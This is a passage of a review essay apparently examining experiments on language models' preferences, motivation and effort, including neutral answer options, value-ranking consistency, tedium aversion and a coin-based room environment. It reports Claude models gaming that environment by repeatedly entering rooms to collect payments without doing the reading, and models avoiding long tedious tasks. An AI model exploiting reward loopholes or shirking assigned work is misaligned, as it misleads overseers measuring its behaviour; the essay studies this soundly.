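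A comparison with people provides better evidence that the ratings measure something besides expected success. The researchers asked 162 participants to judge how motivated either a typical person or an AI system would be to do a task. Those judging a typical person had to assume that the person was capable of doing the task, but their judgements still correlated with the models' ratings at 0.47 across 60 tasks. The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a chatbot can't do. Expected success doesn't explain that rating, although a model could have learned from human writing that volunteering is appealing.

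The prompts that added a reward or a threat left the task unchanged, so they avoid the problem of differing difficulty. They show that an added sentence can change ratings, choices or performance, but not that the rating and the performance changed for the same reason. The threat of punishment raised one and lowered the other, which suggests that they can change separately.

Because all five models carried out the same tasks, the study's data could also be used to check whether GPT-4o's ratings reflect its own motivation. The other four models' average performance on a task is a rough measure of how difficult it is for a model of that generation. If the ratings reflect GPT-4o's own motivation, they should predict its performance even after accounting for that average. Blandfort and Pawar made a similar adjustment for other models' behaviour across nine tests of behaviour, including the exam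 subjects. After the adjustment, what a model said about itself from a description alone added almost nothing to the prediction.

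## What changes when a model may answer "equal" or "it depends"

In the motivation study, a model that found two tasks equally appealing still had to pick one. Researchers like forced choices because every answer helps build a ranking, but the answers don't distinguish a strong preference from indifference or uncertainty.

Suppose a model can sort 20 items for 30 points or 100 items for 10. The short job is better in both respects, so a model that prefers less work or more points should choose it. If the offer is instead 20 items for 10 points or 100 items for 17, the options are nearly tied for the invented model with an indifference point of 18, which chooses the short job about 56 per cent of the time. At temperature zero, an experimenter would record the same preference for both offers.

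Repeating the questions at a higher temperature distinguishes the two offers but doesn't explain the 56 per cent. The model might be indifferent between the jobs. It might give great weight to both the extra work and the extra points, and have no settled way of comparing them. Or its choice might depend on something the prompt leaves out, such as what the points are for. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, separate indifference from conflict in people's answers. People are indifferent about whether a runaway trolley hits an old sandwich or a plastic bag, but conflicted about whether to save their mother or 1,000 people. Flanigan and Si warn that a forced answer at best hides the conflict and at worst is arbitrary.

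### A ranking that vanished

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to estimate how models value many outcomes, and concluded that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by country. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral option had contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the same 11 countries, using either a four-point scale or a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose the midpoint for every pair, so all 11 scored exactly 0.50.

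The question seems to have created this preference. But developers train assistants to treat people equally, so GPT-4o may have learned to give the neutral answer despite having a real preference. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, found cases of this kind. They asked models to choose between social groups without giving any factual basis for the choice, then added the option "Prefer not to answer". Asked whether a man or a woman was more likely to produce a toxic sentence, Qwen 3.5 27B declined 84 per cent of the time. When it did answer, the gap between the sexes was 63 percentage points, compared with 45 when it had to choose.

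Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that the neutral option rarely changed this gap by more than 5 points, but their figures for gender show changes of at least that size in 23 of 50 combinations of model and test. In one test of stereotypes, models declined to choose at least 80 per cent of the time, and the gap shrank for nine of the ten models. A forced choice can therefore reveal a leaning that a neutral answer would hide, or exaggerate a very weak one. Researchers need to test models both with and without the neutral option to find out which has happened.

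### Abstract values and described dilemmas

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how neutral answers affect the agreement between a model's general statements and its choices in particular cases. They tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, which earlier researchers had drawn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published principles for their models.

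In the abstract questions, a model chose which of two values should take priority when they conflict. Mahajan and colleagues used five wordings and ranked the values by the share of comparisons each one won. They then gave the model 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one dilemma, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Another language model had already identified the values behind each action. Choosing an action counted as a win for the values behind it and a loss for those behind the other action. The researchers used these wins and losses to calculate an Elo rating for each value.

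Each model therefore had two rankings of the same 16 values. Mahajan and colleagues compared them with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a value's two ranks, and n is 16. Identical rankings give a correlation of 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. At a correlation of 0.2, a value's two ranks typically differ by 5.8 places, only slightly less than the 6.5 expected from unrelated rankings. At 0.7, the typical difference is 3.6 places.

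When neutral answers were available, the model could also answer "equal" or "it depends", but the rankings left these answers out. The last column of the table shows whether agreement was higher in more capable models, based on the 16 models with a score on a general capability index.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings | Correlation of agreement with capability |
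|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| Neutral allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| Neutral allowed | Neutral allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

The link with capability in the middle row is weaker than it looks. When Mahajan and colleagues used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation instead of a rank correlation, they got 0.42, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

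Agreement rose in the middle condition because weak preferences dropped out of the abstract ranking. Even the most decisive model gave a neutral answer to 48.2 per cent of the abstract questions, and some models did so every time. If a model has firm views on half the pairs and answers the rest arbitrarily, the arbitrary answers pull every value's win rate toward 50 per cent and make the order of closely ranked values unreliable. Removing those answers makes the ranking less noisy, but it then describes only the conflicts in which the model would take a side. A correlation of 0.7 doesn't show that the model's principles predict its choices in the other conflicts.

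Agreement fell sharply in the last condition because many models gave neutral answers to the dilemmas too. Versions of Mistral's 8B model did so in nearly all of them. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that were neutral more than 99 per cent of the time, but a model that was neutral 98 per cent of the time would still leave only 60 decisions for ranking 16 values. Such a ranking is mostly noise, which pushes the correlation toward zero. Some negative correlations are also unsurprising, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of 16 items has a standard deviation of about 0.26. The drop is therefore poor evidence that models act against their stated values, and Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation an unreliable summary in this condition.

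Models differ in how readily they use a neutral option, so the rate of neutral answers is not a pure measure of indecision either. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) asked models whether a set of stated preferences implied that one item ranked above another. Adding the option "there is not enough information to decide" helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise questions that had no answer, but it also led Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose that option when the answer did follow from the information.

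### Showing a model its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues then tried to make the two rankings more alike. Before the dilemmas, they gave each model instructions that included its own abstract ranking from the version with neutral answers. They told the model to identify the values behind each action, find the highest-ranked value for each, and choose the action whose top value ranked higher.

A few small models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, improved modestly. Many others got worse, and the Claude models did so consistently. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier research in which this kind of instruction improved alignment by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six, so sixteen values may be too many for a model to apply.

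The instructions also misrepresent many models' answers. A model that answered that most pairs were equal, or that the choice depended on the situation, received a strict order of all 16 values and an instruction that the higher one must always win. A model could also follow the ranking faithfully and still appear to violate it if its reading of which values supported which action differed from the labels a language model had given the dilemmas.

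### An earlier comparison with forced answers

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) had already compared general principles with particular choices, using forced answers for both. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and asked each in ten wordings. For each question they also wrote several scenarios that changed one detail at a time.

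Their simplest measure is the absolute deviation, D = |P(A | context) − P(A)|. P(A) is how often the model endorses its favoured principle in the general questions, and P(A | context) is how often its choices in the scenarios fit that principle. If a model endorses a principle 90 per cent of the time and follows it 50 per cent of the time, D is 0.4. The average D was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

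Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which gives more weight to departures from a nearly certain answer. A fall from 90 to 50 per cent gives a divergence of 0.51, while a fall from 70 to 30 gives 0.34, although D is 0.4 in both cases. The average divergence was 0.697 for GPT-4.1 and 0.424 for Gemini. Both measures come from the same counts of answers, so they can't show anything about internal reasoning, although Gu and colleagues interpret the difference between the models as a deeper change in GPT's.

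A model can deviate from a principle it has endorsed without having inconsistent preferences. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable. It then chose to steer a car into one person to save five, but refused when the car would hit two. Gu and colleagues count the refusal as a departure from its principle. But a model that weighs saving lives against not causing deaths could consistently give all three answers if its indifference point were between one victim and two.

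Models don't always choose an option when the format requires one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave neutral replies to about 84 per cent of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of their comparison, although it did choose options in the scenarios. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) had already found that all ten models tested on a political questionnaire often failed to choose an option unless the prompt required it. In a sample of these replies, 95 per cent emphasised that the model could not express an opinion.

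### Are these choices "revealed"?

Gu and colleagues call the scenario answers "revealed preferences". Wang and colleagues object that these choices are just as hypothetical as the general questions, because the model had no reason to infer that it was really controlling a trolley. Nottingham, a co-author of *Mind the Gap*, describes herself in a blog post as an apologist for forced choices, but she objects to the prompts in which Gu and colleagues give the model a human identity. One prompt tells the model it is Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000 a year, and asks which of two women he likes.

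The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* usually cast the model as an AI system, which is a more plausible role than Peter's. However, the prompt in the version with neutral answers still labels the scenario "a moral dilemma with two possible actions", and nothing happens after the model chooses. Both studies therefore compare general hypothetical choices with specific ones. Their results show how much a model's answers depend on detail and on the available options, but not whether the model would act on those answers.

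### Trade-offs inferred from medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models a neutral option that had its own downside. The models read descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The models also separately estimated the probability that the patient had the condition.

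Together, the model's estimates and decisions imply how it weighs different mistakes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. When the probability of illness is p, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 4p. To keep the expected penalty lowest, the model should rule the illness out below 12.5 per cent, diagnose it above 50 per cent and defer in between. If the penalty for deferring is only 0.1, the range for deferring widens to between 2.5 and 90 per cent. Yamin and colleagues inferred the penalties from the decisions, using the same kind of statistical model that others applied to hotel rooms. They also asked the models directly what penalties they would assign.

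The table shows how often a model's actual decision was the best one according to each set of costs.

| Model | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs it stated in general | Costs it stated for individual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 24.2% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 41.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 54.8% | 60.4% |

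Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models have substantial but imperfect internal coherence and describe their own priorities poorly. The contrast is greatest for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whose stated costs predicted its decisions less well than picking one of the three actions at random. Costs that the researchers fitted to those same decisions have an advantage in predicting them, but fitting two cost ratios is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points. However, the costs Llama stated for individual cases predicted its decisions almost as well as the fitted ones.

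A high score doesn't always mean that a model weighed its options carefully. In some settings the models almost always deferred, which a very low penalty for deferring easily reproduces. Stating a probability in the prompt made the models more decisive and changed the fitted penalties, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate, so their willingness to commit depended partly on how the prompt presented the uncertainty.

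Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted ratios moved the wrong way in a quarter of settings. The decisions were hypothetical because the models weren't treating actual patients.

### Neutral answers in effort experiments

These studies all concern values and decisions, not effort, and neutral answers may be rarer when the question is about work. A reader commenting on Nottingham's post guesses that a language model's strong preferences are more like a dislike of repetitive work than a ranking of privacy above justice. The same statistical problem still applies to questions about work, and it is worst near the indifference point, where weak preferences are most common.

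Suppose the invented model may now answer "equal" or "it depends" when it compares 20 items for 10 points with 100 items for a larger reward. It might respond like this:

| Reward for the long job | Accepts when forced | Accepts | Refuses | Neutral | Accepts, neutral answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 27% | 5% | 45% | 50% | 10% |
| 18 points | 50% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| 22 points | 73% | 45% | 5% | 50% | 90% |

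Removing the neutral answers leaves the indifference point at 18 but more than doubles the slope of the choice curve, from 0.25 to 0.55. The language model appears far more sensitive to reward only because its weak preferences have been excluded, as they were from the abstract rankings in *Mind the Gap*. At 18 points, only about three of 30 trials would give a decisive answer. Experimenters should therefore report the share of neutral answers at every reward, along with the shares of the two decisive answers. They can also include neutral answers in the analysis, using versions of the Bradley-Terry model that allow ties, which have existed since the 1960s. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

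In this example the forced 50 per cent reflects indifference, because the model calls most of the offers neutral when it can. Another model might also score 50 per cent by firmly accepting in half the wordings and firmly refusing in the other half, and a third might do so by always picking the first option. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking the first option as a way of expressing indifference when no neutral answer is available, because averaging over both orders makes their utility models fit much better. But simple position bias could produce the same improvement. A forced 50 per cent may therefore mark an indifference point, but the experimenter needs to check what the model does when "equal" is available and when the reward changes.

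Experimenters also need to count "equal" and "it depends" separately. If a model answers "it depends", the experimenter can supply the missing information, such as what the points buy, and see whether it then decides. If it answers "equal", the experimenter can add one point to the long job. An indifferent model should now prefer the long job. If it still doesn't choose, it may be in the state Flanigan and Si call conflict, or it may be treating small differences as unimportant.

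In effort experiments where the model must do the work it chooses, a neutral answer that ends the exchange is the easiest option, so a model that avoids work might choose it for that reason alone. The experimenter could prevent this by assigning one of the two jobs at random whenever the model answers "equal". Refusing both jobs would then be a separate option, as in *Social Priors* (2026), which lets models opt out of creative and tedious tasks and uses opting out as the zero point for their utilities.

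## Choosing a short or a long task and then performing it

Wang and colleagues offered 20 models a short and a long version of the same task and told them to carry out the one they chose. Anthropic had also told Claude to complete the tasks it picked, but those tasks differed in subject, difficulty and purpose. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, both versions involved the same kind of work, but the long one had a list with twice as many items.

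| Task | Type | Shortest pair | Longest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert Fahrenheit temperatures to Celsius | Tedious | 5 or 10 | 80 or 160 |
| Convert numbers to Roman numerals | Tedious | 5 or 10 | 80 or 160 |
| Sort words into alphabetical order | Tedious | 5 or 10 | 80 or 160 |
| Write crossword clues | Creative | 5 or 10 | 80 or 160 |
| Invent joke meanings for real acronyms | Creative | 5 or 10 | 80 or 160 |
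| Write one-sentence metaphors | Creative | 1 or 2 | 16 or 32 |

Each task came in five pairs of lengths, each double the one before. The prompt showed both lists and the number of items in each. The experimenters told the model to answer A or B and then complete that list without showing any working. They randomized whether the shorter list came first. With 30 trials for each pair of lengths, every model made 900 choices.

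### Comparing lists of equal length

A metaphor takes more text than a Roman numeral, so 16 metaphors may be more work than 16 numerals. Wang and colleagues therefore measured effort in output tokens, counting both the answer and any reasoning the model wrote before it. For each model and task, they fitted a logistic curve:

P(shorter) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log₂T)))

T is the average number of tokens the model produces when it completes the shorter list. Because log₂T rises by one each time T doubles, b is the change in log-odds with each doubling, while a moves the whole curve up or down. For example, a hypothetical model with a = −7 and b = 1 for tedious tasks would pick the shorter list 50 per cent of the time when that list takes 128 tokens, 73 per cent at 256 tokens and 88 per cent at 512.

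Wang and colleagues then averaged the height of each curve over the middle 80 per cent of the model's range of output lengths. Suppose the invented model's a is −9 for creative tasks, so that its curve for those tasks reaches 50 per cent only at 512 tokens. Between 64 and 1,024 tokens, its average chance of picking the shorter list is 68 per cent for tedious tasks and 32 per cent for creative ones. The difference, about 0.37, is the model's tedium gap.

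This gap measures how differently a model treats tedious and creative work, not how much it avoids work in general. A model that always takes the shorter list has a gap of zero, and so does one that always takes the longer list. A positive gap can come from avoiding long tedious lists, choosing long creative ones, or both.

### The gap in more capable models

When tasks required the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter list more often if the work was tedious. This gap was larger in models with higher scores on a general capability index. The correlation was 0.83 (p = 0.01) among the nine models that always reason before answering. It was 0.58 among the nine that ran without reasoning, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.10). The other two models decide for themselves how much to reason, and Wang and colleagues did not fit a trend to them.

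Nine models are too few to measure a correlation precisely. The 95 per cent confidence intervals run from about 0.37 to 0.96 for the reasoning models and from −0.14 to 0.90 for the others. They overlap too much to show whether reasoning affects the trend.

Wang and colleagues also tried six alternatives to their capability index, including other test scores, user ratings and release date. The correlations were all positive but ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for the reasoning models and from 0.32 to 0.78 for the others. Since newer models also tend to be more capable, the experiment can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of newer training methods. Wang and colleagues make no claim about which is responsible.

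Among models without reasoning, the gap grew mainly because the more capable ones chose the shorter tedious lists more often. The more capable reasoning models did this too, but they also chose longer creative lists.

### Errors, item counts and helpfulness

Wang and colleagues interpret the gap as an aversion to tedium. They argue that developers have no reason to train this aversion deliberately, since many customers want to automate dull work. They also argue that models can't simply be saving tokens, because they are more willing to take the longer list when the work is creative. However, tedious and creative lists of the same length also differ in ways other than tedium.

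One difference is that a temperature conversion can be wrong, whereas metaphors vary only in quality. If a model gets each conversion right 99.5 per cent of the time, its chance of a perfect list is 98 per cent with 5 items and 95 per cent with 10, but 67 per cent with 80 and 45 per cent with 160. A model that favours error-free answers would therefore choose the shorter list more often as the lists grow, even if tedium had no effect on its choice. The ban on showing working makes mistakes more likely in models that can't reason before answering.

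On its own, this explanation predicts that the gap should shrink in stronger models because they make fewer mistakes. It fits the results only if stronger models are also better at anticipating their mistakes. Wang and colleagues report choices and token counts but not how many items the models got right. A tedious task with almost no risk of error, such as copying words, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

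Wang and colleagues wanted tasks that stay the same at any length, but sorting 160 words takes more work per word than sorting five, because the model has to place each word among all the others.

Lists matched by tokens also differ in their number of items. If a converted temperature takes 3 tokens and a metaphor takes 24, then 480 tokens cover 160 temperatures but 20 metaphors. The prompt gives the number of items, not the number of tokens, so a model that avoids large item counts would appear to avoid tedium. Crossword clues and acronyms had the same item counts as the tedious tasks, but a list of 160 clues takes more text than a list of 160 temperatures. If models still choose the long list of clues more often than the long list of temperatures, neither length nor item count can explain the difference.

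Helpfulness could also contribute to the gap. A model trained to be helpful might choose the longer creative list because a user who wants a metaphor may like having 32 to choose from. But a user with 160 temperatures to convert would also be better off with the full list, and no user in the experiment asked for either one.

The design of *Social Priors* suggests a way to test this. It uses the same instruction to choose a task and complete it, with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, but varies who benefits. The prompt may say that a user needs the work, that a third party will use it, that the model is doing it for its own interest, or that no one will read it. If models choose long creative lists because such lists seem helpful, that preference should weaken when the prompt says no one will read the result.

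### No price for the extra work

Wang and colleagues offered no reward for either list, so their results can show that a model avoids extra work but not how much reward would make it choose that work. The invented model's curve reaches 50 per cent at 128 tokens, the length at which it begins to favour the shorter tedious list, but the experiment can't show how many points would make it choose the longer one.

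An experimenter could test whether a model is averse to tedium by offering 10 points for the shorter list and between 10 and 40 for the longer one, and fitting a choice curve at each length. Such a model should need more extra points for a long list of conversions than for an equally long list of metaphors. The curves would also show how the number of extra points needed grows with the amount of extra work. In the original design, the longer list is always twice the length of the shorter one, so a model may be following a rule such as "take the smaller number".

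### Output tokens as a measure of effort

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that output tokens are only a rough measure of effort. The model runs its computation once for each token, so the token count is a reasonable guide to the computing used. It is less clear whether 500 tokens of sorted words and 500 tokens of metaphors are equally demanding.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) provides evidence that token counts follow difficulty in two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one is also among the 20 in the tedium experiment. Hu and Wang gave both models six kinds of reasoning problems that people had already solved and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 within each kind of problem. In arithmetic, harder versions, such as adding three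 numbers instead of two, took more tokens on average in 47 of 48 comparisons.

Many reasoning models also have an effort setting that lets users ask for more or less reasoning. In Hu and Wang's study, raising it from low to high barely changed the number of tokens used for arithmetic. They conclude that the setting limits how much the model can reason, while training determines how much it reasons within that limit on each problem.

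Longer tasks give a different result. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on exam questions and multi-step programming jobs. To measure the cost of extra reasoning, they compared only tasks that a model solved at every effort setting. In one set of programming jobs, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for these tasks rose from $0.27 to $1.24 between settings, as the model took about twice as many steps. In the most extreme case, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest. At high settings, agents (models that act in several steps) also spent a larger share of their work checking their own results.

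These findings are compatible, since a model has more opportunity for extra reasoning on a long programming job than on a short sum. Lists of 160 conversions could be closer to the long jobs, because a model can check every item several times. If so, token counts would depend on the effort setting as well as the task.

That could change the tedium gap even if every choice stayed the same. Suppose a higher setting doubles the tokens that the invented model uses for tedious tasks but not for creative ones. Its curve for tedious tasks moves one doubling to the right, and its average over the range from 64 to 1,024 tokens falls from 68 to 50 per cent. The gap then falls from 0.37 to 0.18. Repeating the tedium experiment at several effort settings would show how much the setting affects the gap.

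Which tokens researchers count also matters. Sun and colleagues found that with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at the low reasoning setting, and cost about 4.6 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from input tokens, because the model reprocessed its growing history at every step. Counting only output tokens would miss this work, which is a minor problem for a single list of conversions but a larger one in a study of effort on long jobs.

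Longer output doesn't always mean more effort, either. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the study that promised models $1,000, the threat of losing money made answers longer on average but lowered their effort scores. Padding is less of a problem in the tedium experiment because each list must have a fixed number of items.

### Position bias and coherence

Wang and colleagues ran two further experiments in which models chose between questions to answer and between occupational tasks to work on. They measured coherence by counting cycles in these choices. For questions, the proportion of trios that formed a cycle fell as capability rose (r = −0.67, p < 0.01), while preferences became stronger (r = 0.51, p = 0.02). They take this as support for Mazeika and colleagues' claim that coherence grows with capability, here in choices about work to do.

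Position bias weakens this evidence. Wang and colleagues counted cycles in the raw choices, and a model that always picks the first option will form cycles in about a quarter of trios when the order is random. Llama 3.3 70B came close to always picking the first option with occupational tasks. When two tasks were equally attractive, the odds that it would pick the first were 257 to 1.

When Wang and colleagues left out the models with strong position biases, the trend for occupational tasks was no longer statistically significant (r = −0.25, p = 0.42, with 13 models). The trend for questions remained significant by the ordinary correlation (r = −0.60, p = 0.02, with 14 models) but not by the rank correlation (−0.43, p = 0.13). Some of the lost significance is due to the smaller sample. With 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.70 to 0.35, which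 is consistent with a substantial trend or with none.

The results without the strongly biased models are more informative about whether models have stable preferences among tasks. A model that always takes the first option is following a consistent rule, and the resulting cycles are not evidence that its preferences among tasks conflict. Wang and colleagues consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict whether a model's choices will be consistent with each other.

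Stronger preferences also reduce cycles without making the underlying ranking more consistent. Suppose a model's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, with three options spaced one unit apart. If it chooses once between each pair, chance produces a cycle about 13 per cent of the time. With the options two units apart, this falls to 3 per cent. The trends in coherence and strength are therefore partly the same finding.

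Position bias could also affect the tedium gap, because the curves for short and long lists include no term for position. Suppose that, without position bias, a model would pick the shorter list 73 per cent of the time for tedious tasks and 27 per cent for creative ones. A position effect of 2 in log-odds would change these shares to 61 and 39 per cent, reducing the difference from 46 percentage points to 22.

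In the other two experiments, models without reasoning had much larger position biases than the rest, averaging 230 Elo points against 94 for questions and 417 against 101 for occupational tasks. Their biases did not fall steadily as capability rose, so they probably don't explain why the tedium gap grows, but they may help explain why the trend is less clear among these models.

### What performing the task adds

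As in the motivation study, the model makes its choice before any work begins. *Social Priors* reads the choice from the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A and B. Wang and colleagues cut off the occupational tasks at 300 tokens to save money, but the model had no information about this limit when it chose.

Only the expectation of work can influence the choice, and the prompt creates that expectation. An experimenter could test whether it matters by offering the same pairs of lists with and without the instruction to complete the chosen one. If the curves were the same, the expectation would have made no difference, and the hypothetical version, which uses less compute, would work just as well.

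When each trial starts in a fresh session, the work also can't influence later choices. Offering a second choice in the same session, after the model has finished a long list, would be closer to the human case, but the model might repeat its first answer just because that answer is still in its context.

Letting the model finish the task provides a check on its choice. If a model picks 160 conversions but stops after 90, counting the completed items shows that it has not accepted the effort it chose. An analysis of only the letter on the first line would record it as willing to do all 160.

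### Rooms with fees and payments

In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) added costs and rewards to choices that the model acts on. They built a virtual environment with four rooms off a hallway, each containing 20 letters addressed to an AI assistant. A model could enter a room, read letters, return to the hallway or wait, and it automatically replied to every letter it read. To write the letters for one room, they first asked each model 300 times what it would like to talk about or work on.

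| Room | Fee to enter (cost condition) | Payment for entering (reward condition) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated interests | 20 coins | 2 coins |
| Coding problems | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Repetitive tasks, such as listing facts | 10 coins | 10 coins |
| Criticism and belittling remarks | 2 coins | 20 coins |

Each session began with a tour in which the model saw the first 25 words of every letter. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 each completed ten sessions with no coins, ten with fees and ten with payments. The fees or payments began after the model read four letters. In the sessions with fees, the model received 200 coins to spend.

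Tagliabue and Dung measured preference by the share of letters a model read from each room, not by the time it spent there. The two measures could differ considerably because Opus 4 spent much of its time waiting and writing reflections instead of reading. The table gives the average share of letters read from the room of stated interests, with the average number of those letters per session in brackets.

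| Model | No coins | Fees | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% (4.6) | 36% (6.0) | 33% (3.6) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% (9.8) | 28% (3.8) | 25% (2.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% (2.7) | 27% (3.3) | 19% (2.3) |

With no coins involved, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read well over a quarter of their letters in the room built around their stated interests. Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference, and in four of its ten sessions it read exactly two letters from each room. It had also stated more evenly spread interests than the other two models when asked the question with "complete freedom" in it.

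Tagliabue and Dung report a reliable correlation between the models' stated preferences and their behavior. But the other rooms contained coding problems, chores and insults, so a model might have preferred the first room only because its letters were better to discuss. Adding a room about pleasant topics the model had not named would test whether its stated interests affected its choice.

The models' stated interests depended partly on the question. Sonnet 4's answers yielded the keyword "consciousness" about 80 times in 100 responses when it was asked what it would most like to talk about or work on, but only 25 times when it was invited to talk about anything it liked. The models' descriptions of their own wellbeing were even less stable. When Tagliabue and Dung told Opus 4 to format its answers to a wellbeing questionnaire as computer code, its average score rose from 178 to 204 on a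 scale from 42 to 294, a change more than five times the typical variation between repetitions.

### What the coins changed

When the rooms charged fees, the share of Opus 4's letters that came from its preferred room fell from 42 to 36 per cent. But it read more letters from that room than before, because it read more letters overall. Tagliabue and Dung call Opus 4's declines under fees and payments significant, but a t-test on their session figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for each. Sonnet 4's share fell much further. Confusion may explain some of that fall, since Sonnet 4 often got stuck in loops and failed to understand that one fee let it keep reading.

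The fees were also too low to force much of a trade-off. The 200 coins were enough for ten visits to the most expensive room, and a single visit gave access to all 20 letters. The models' average final balances ranged from 130 to 173 coins, and the coins had no other use.

If a model has unused coins and nothing else to buy, its continued visits to the preferred room don't show how strongly it prefers the room, because it gives up nothing by paying. Tagliabue and Dung argue that demand for the room should have come close to zero because it cost ten times as much as the cheapest one. They cite the economic finding that a 10 per cent price rise typically reduces purchases by about 10 per cent, but that finding is about people who could spend the money on something else.

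Payments had a clearer effect on Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which read more letters in the room of criticism than in any other. Sonnet 3.7 read about six critical letters per session but collected an average of 1,150 coins. Each entry paid at most 20 coins, so it must have entered rooms at least 57 times in an average session. It had found that it could collect the payment, leave without reading anything and come straight back.

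Sonnet 4 did the same in several sessions, collecting more than 900 coins in two of them. Opus 4 exploited the loophole less often. In one session it decided it should resist collecting coins and spent most of the remaining time in the hallway.

Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that paying for entry separated the coins from the letters, but argue that the differences between the models show that the content still mattered. Those differences could also arise because some models found the loophole sooner or understood the rules better. The session totals also appear to include the four letters that each model read before coins were involved. Where sessions averaged 10 to 12 letters, those four would make up at least a third of the total and make the effect of the payments look smaller than it was.

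Each room had only one fee and one payment, so the results can't give an indifference point. Paying for each letter the model answers would close the loophole, and varying that payment from 1 to 50 coins would show whether, at some amount, the model chooses a critical letter over a preferred one half the time. The coins would also need a use, such as buying access to the preferred room, to give the model a reason to earn them.

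## Whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder

The coins that models earned in Tagliabue and Dung's rooms had no use. An experimenter could instead find out which outcomes a model prefers and offer one as the reward for good work. If the work improves, the offer has an incentive effect, and the preference influences how well the model works as well as how it answers questions.

### Utilities for 500 outcomes

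A method for finding such outcomes comes from *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of the world. One description had the model receiving a pet parrot, and another had AI systems gaining the right to own property. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. Mazeika and colleagues asked in both orders and fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

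P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If two outcomes' averages differ by 1 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84 per cent of the time. If each variance is 2, the figure falls to 69 per cent.

More capable models had firmer preferences and fewer cycles, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of trios formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems that may guide what they do. Their closest test of action used open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

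However, naming one painting takes no more work than naming another. Arbitrary answers would not form such an orderly ranking, so coherence is good evidence that the answers have a common source. But a model could rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and still work no harder for the first than for the last.

### Offering preferred outcomes as prizes

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) directly tested whether a preferred outcome makes a model work harder. They used DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Ackerman's forum post *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes the same experiment.

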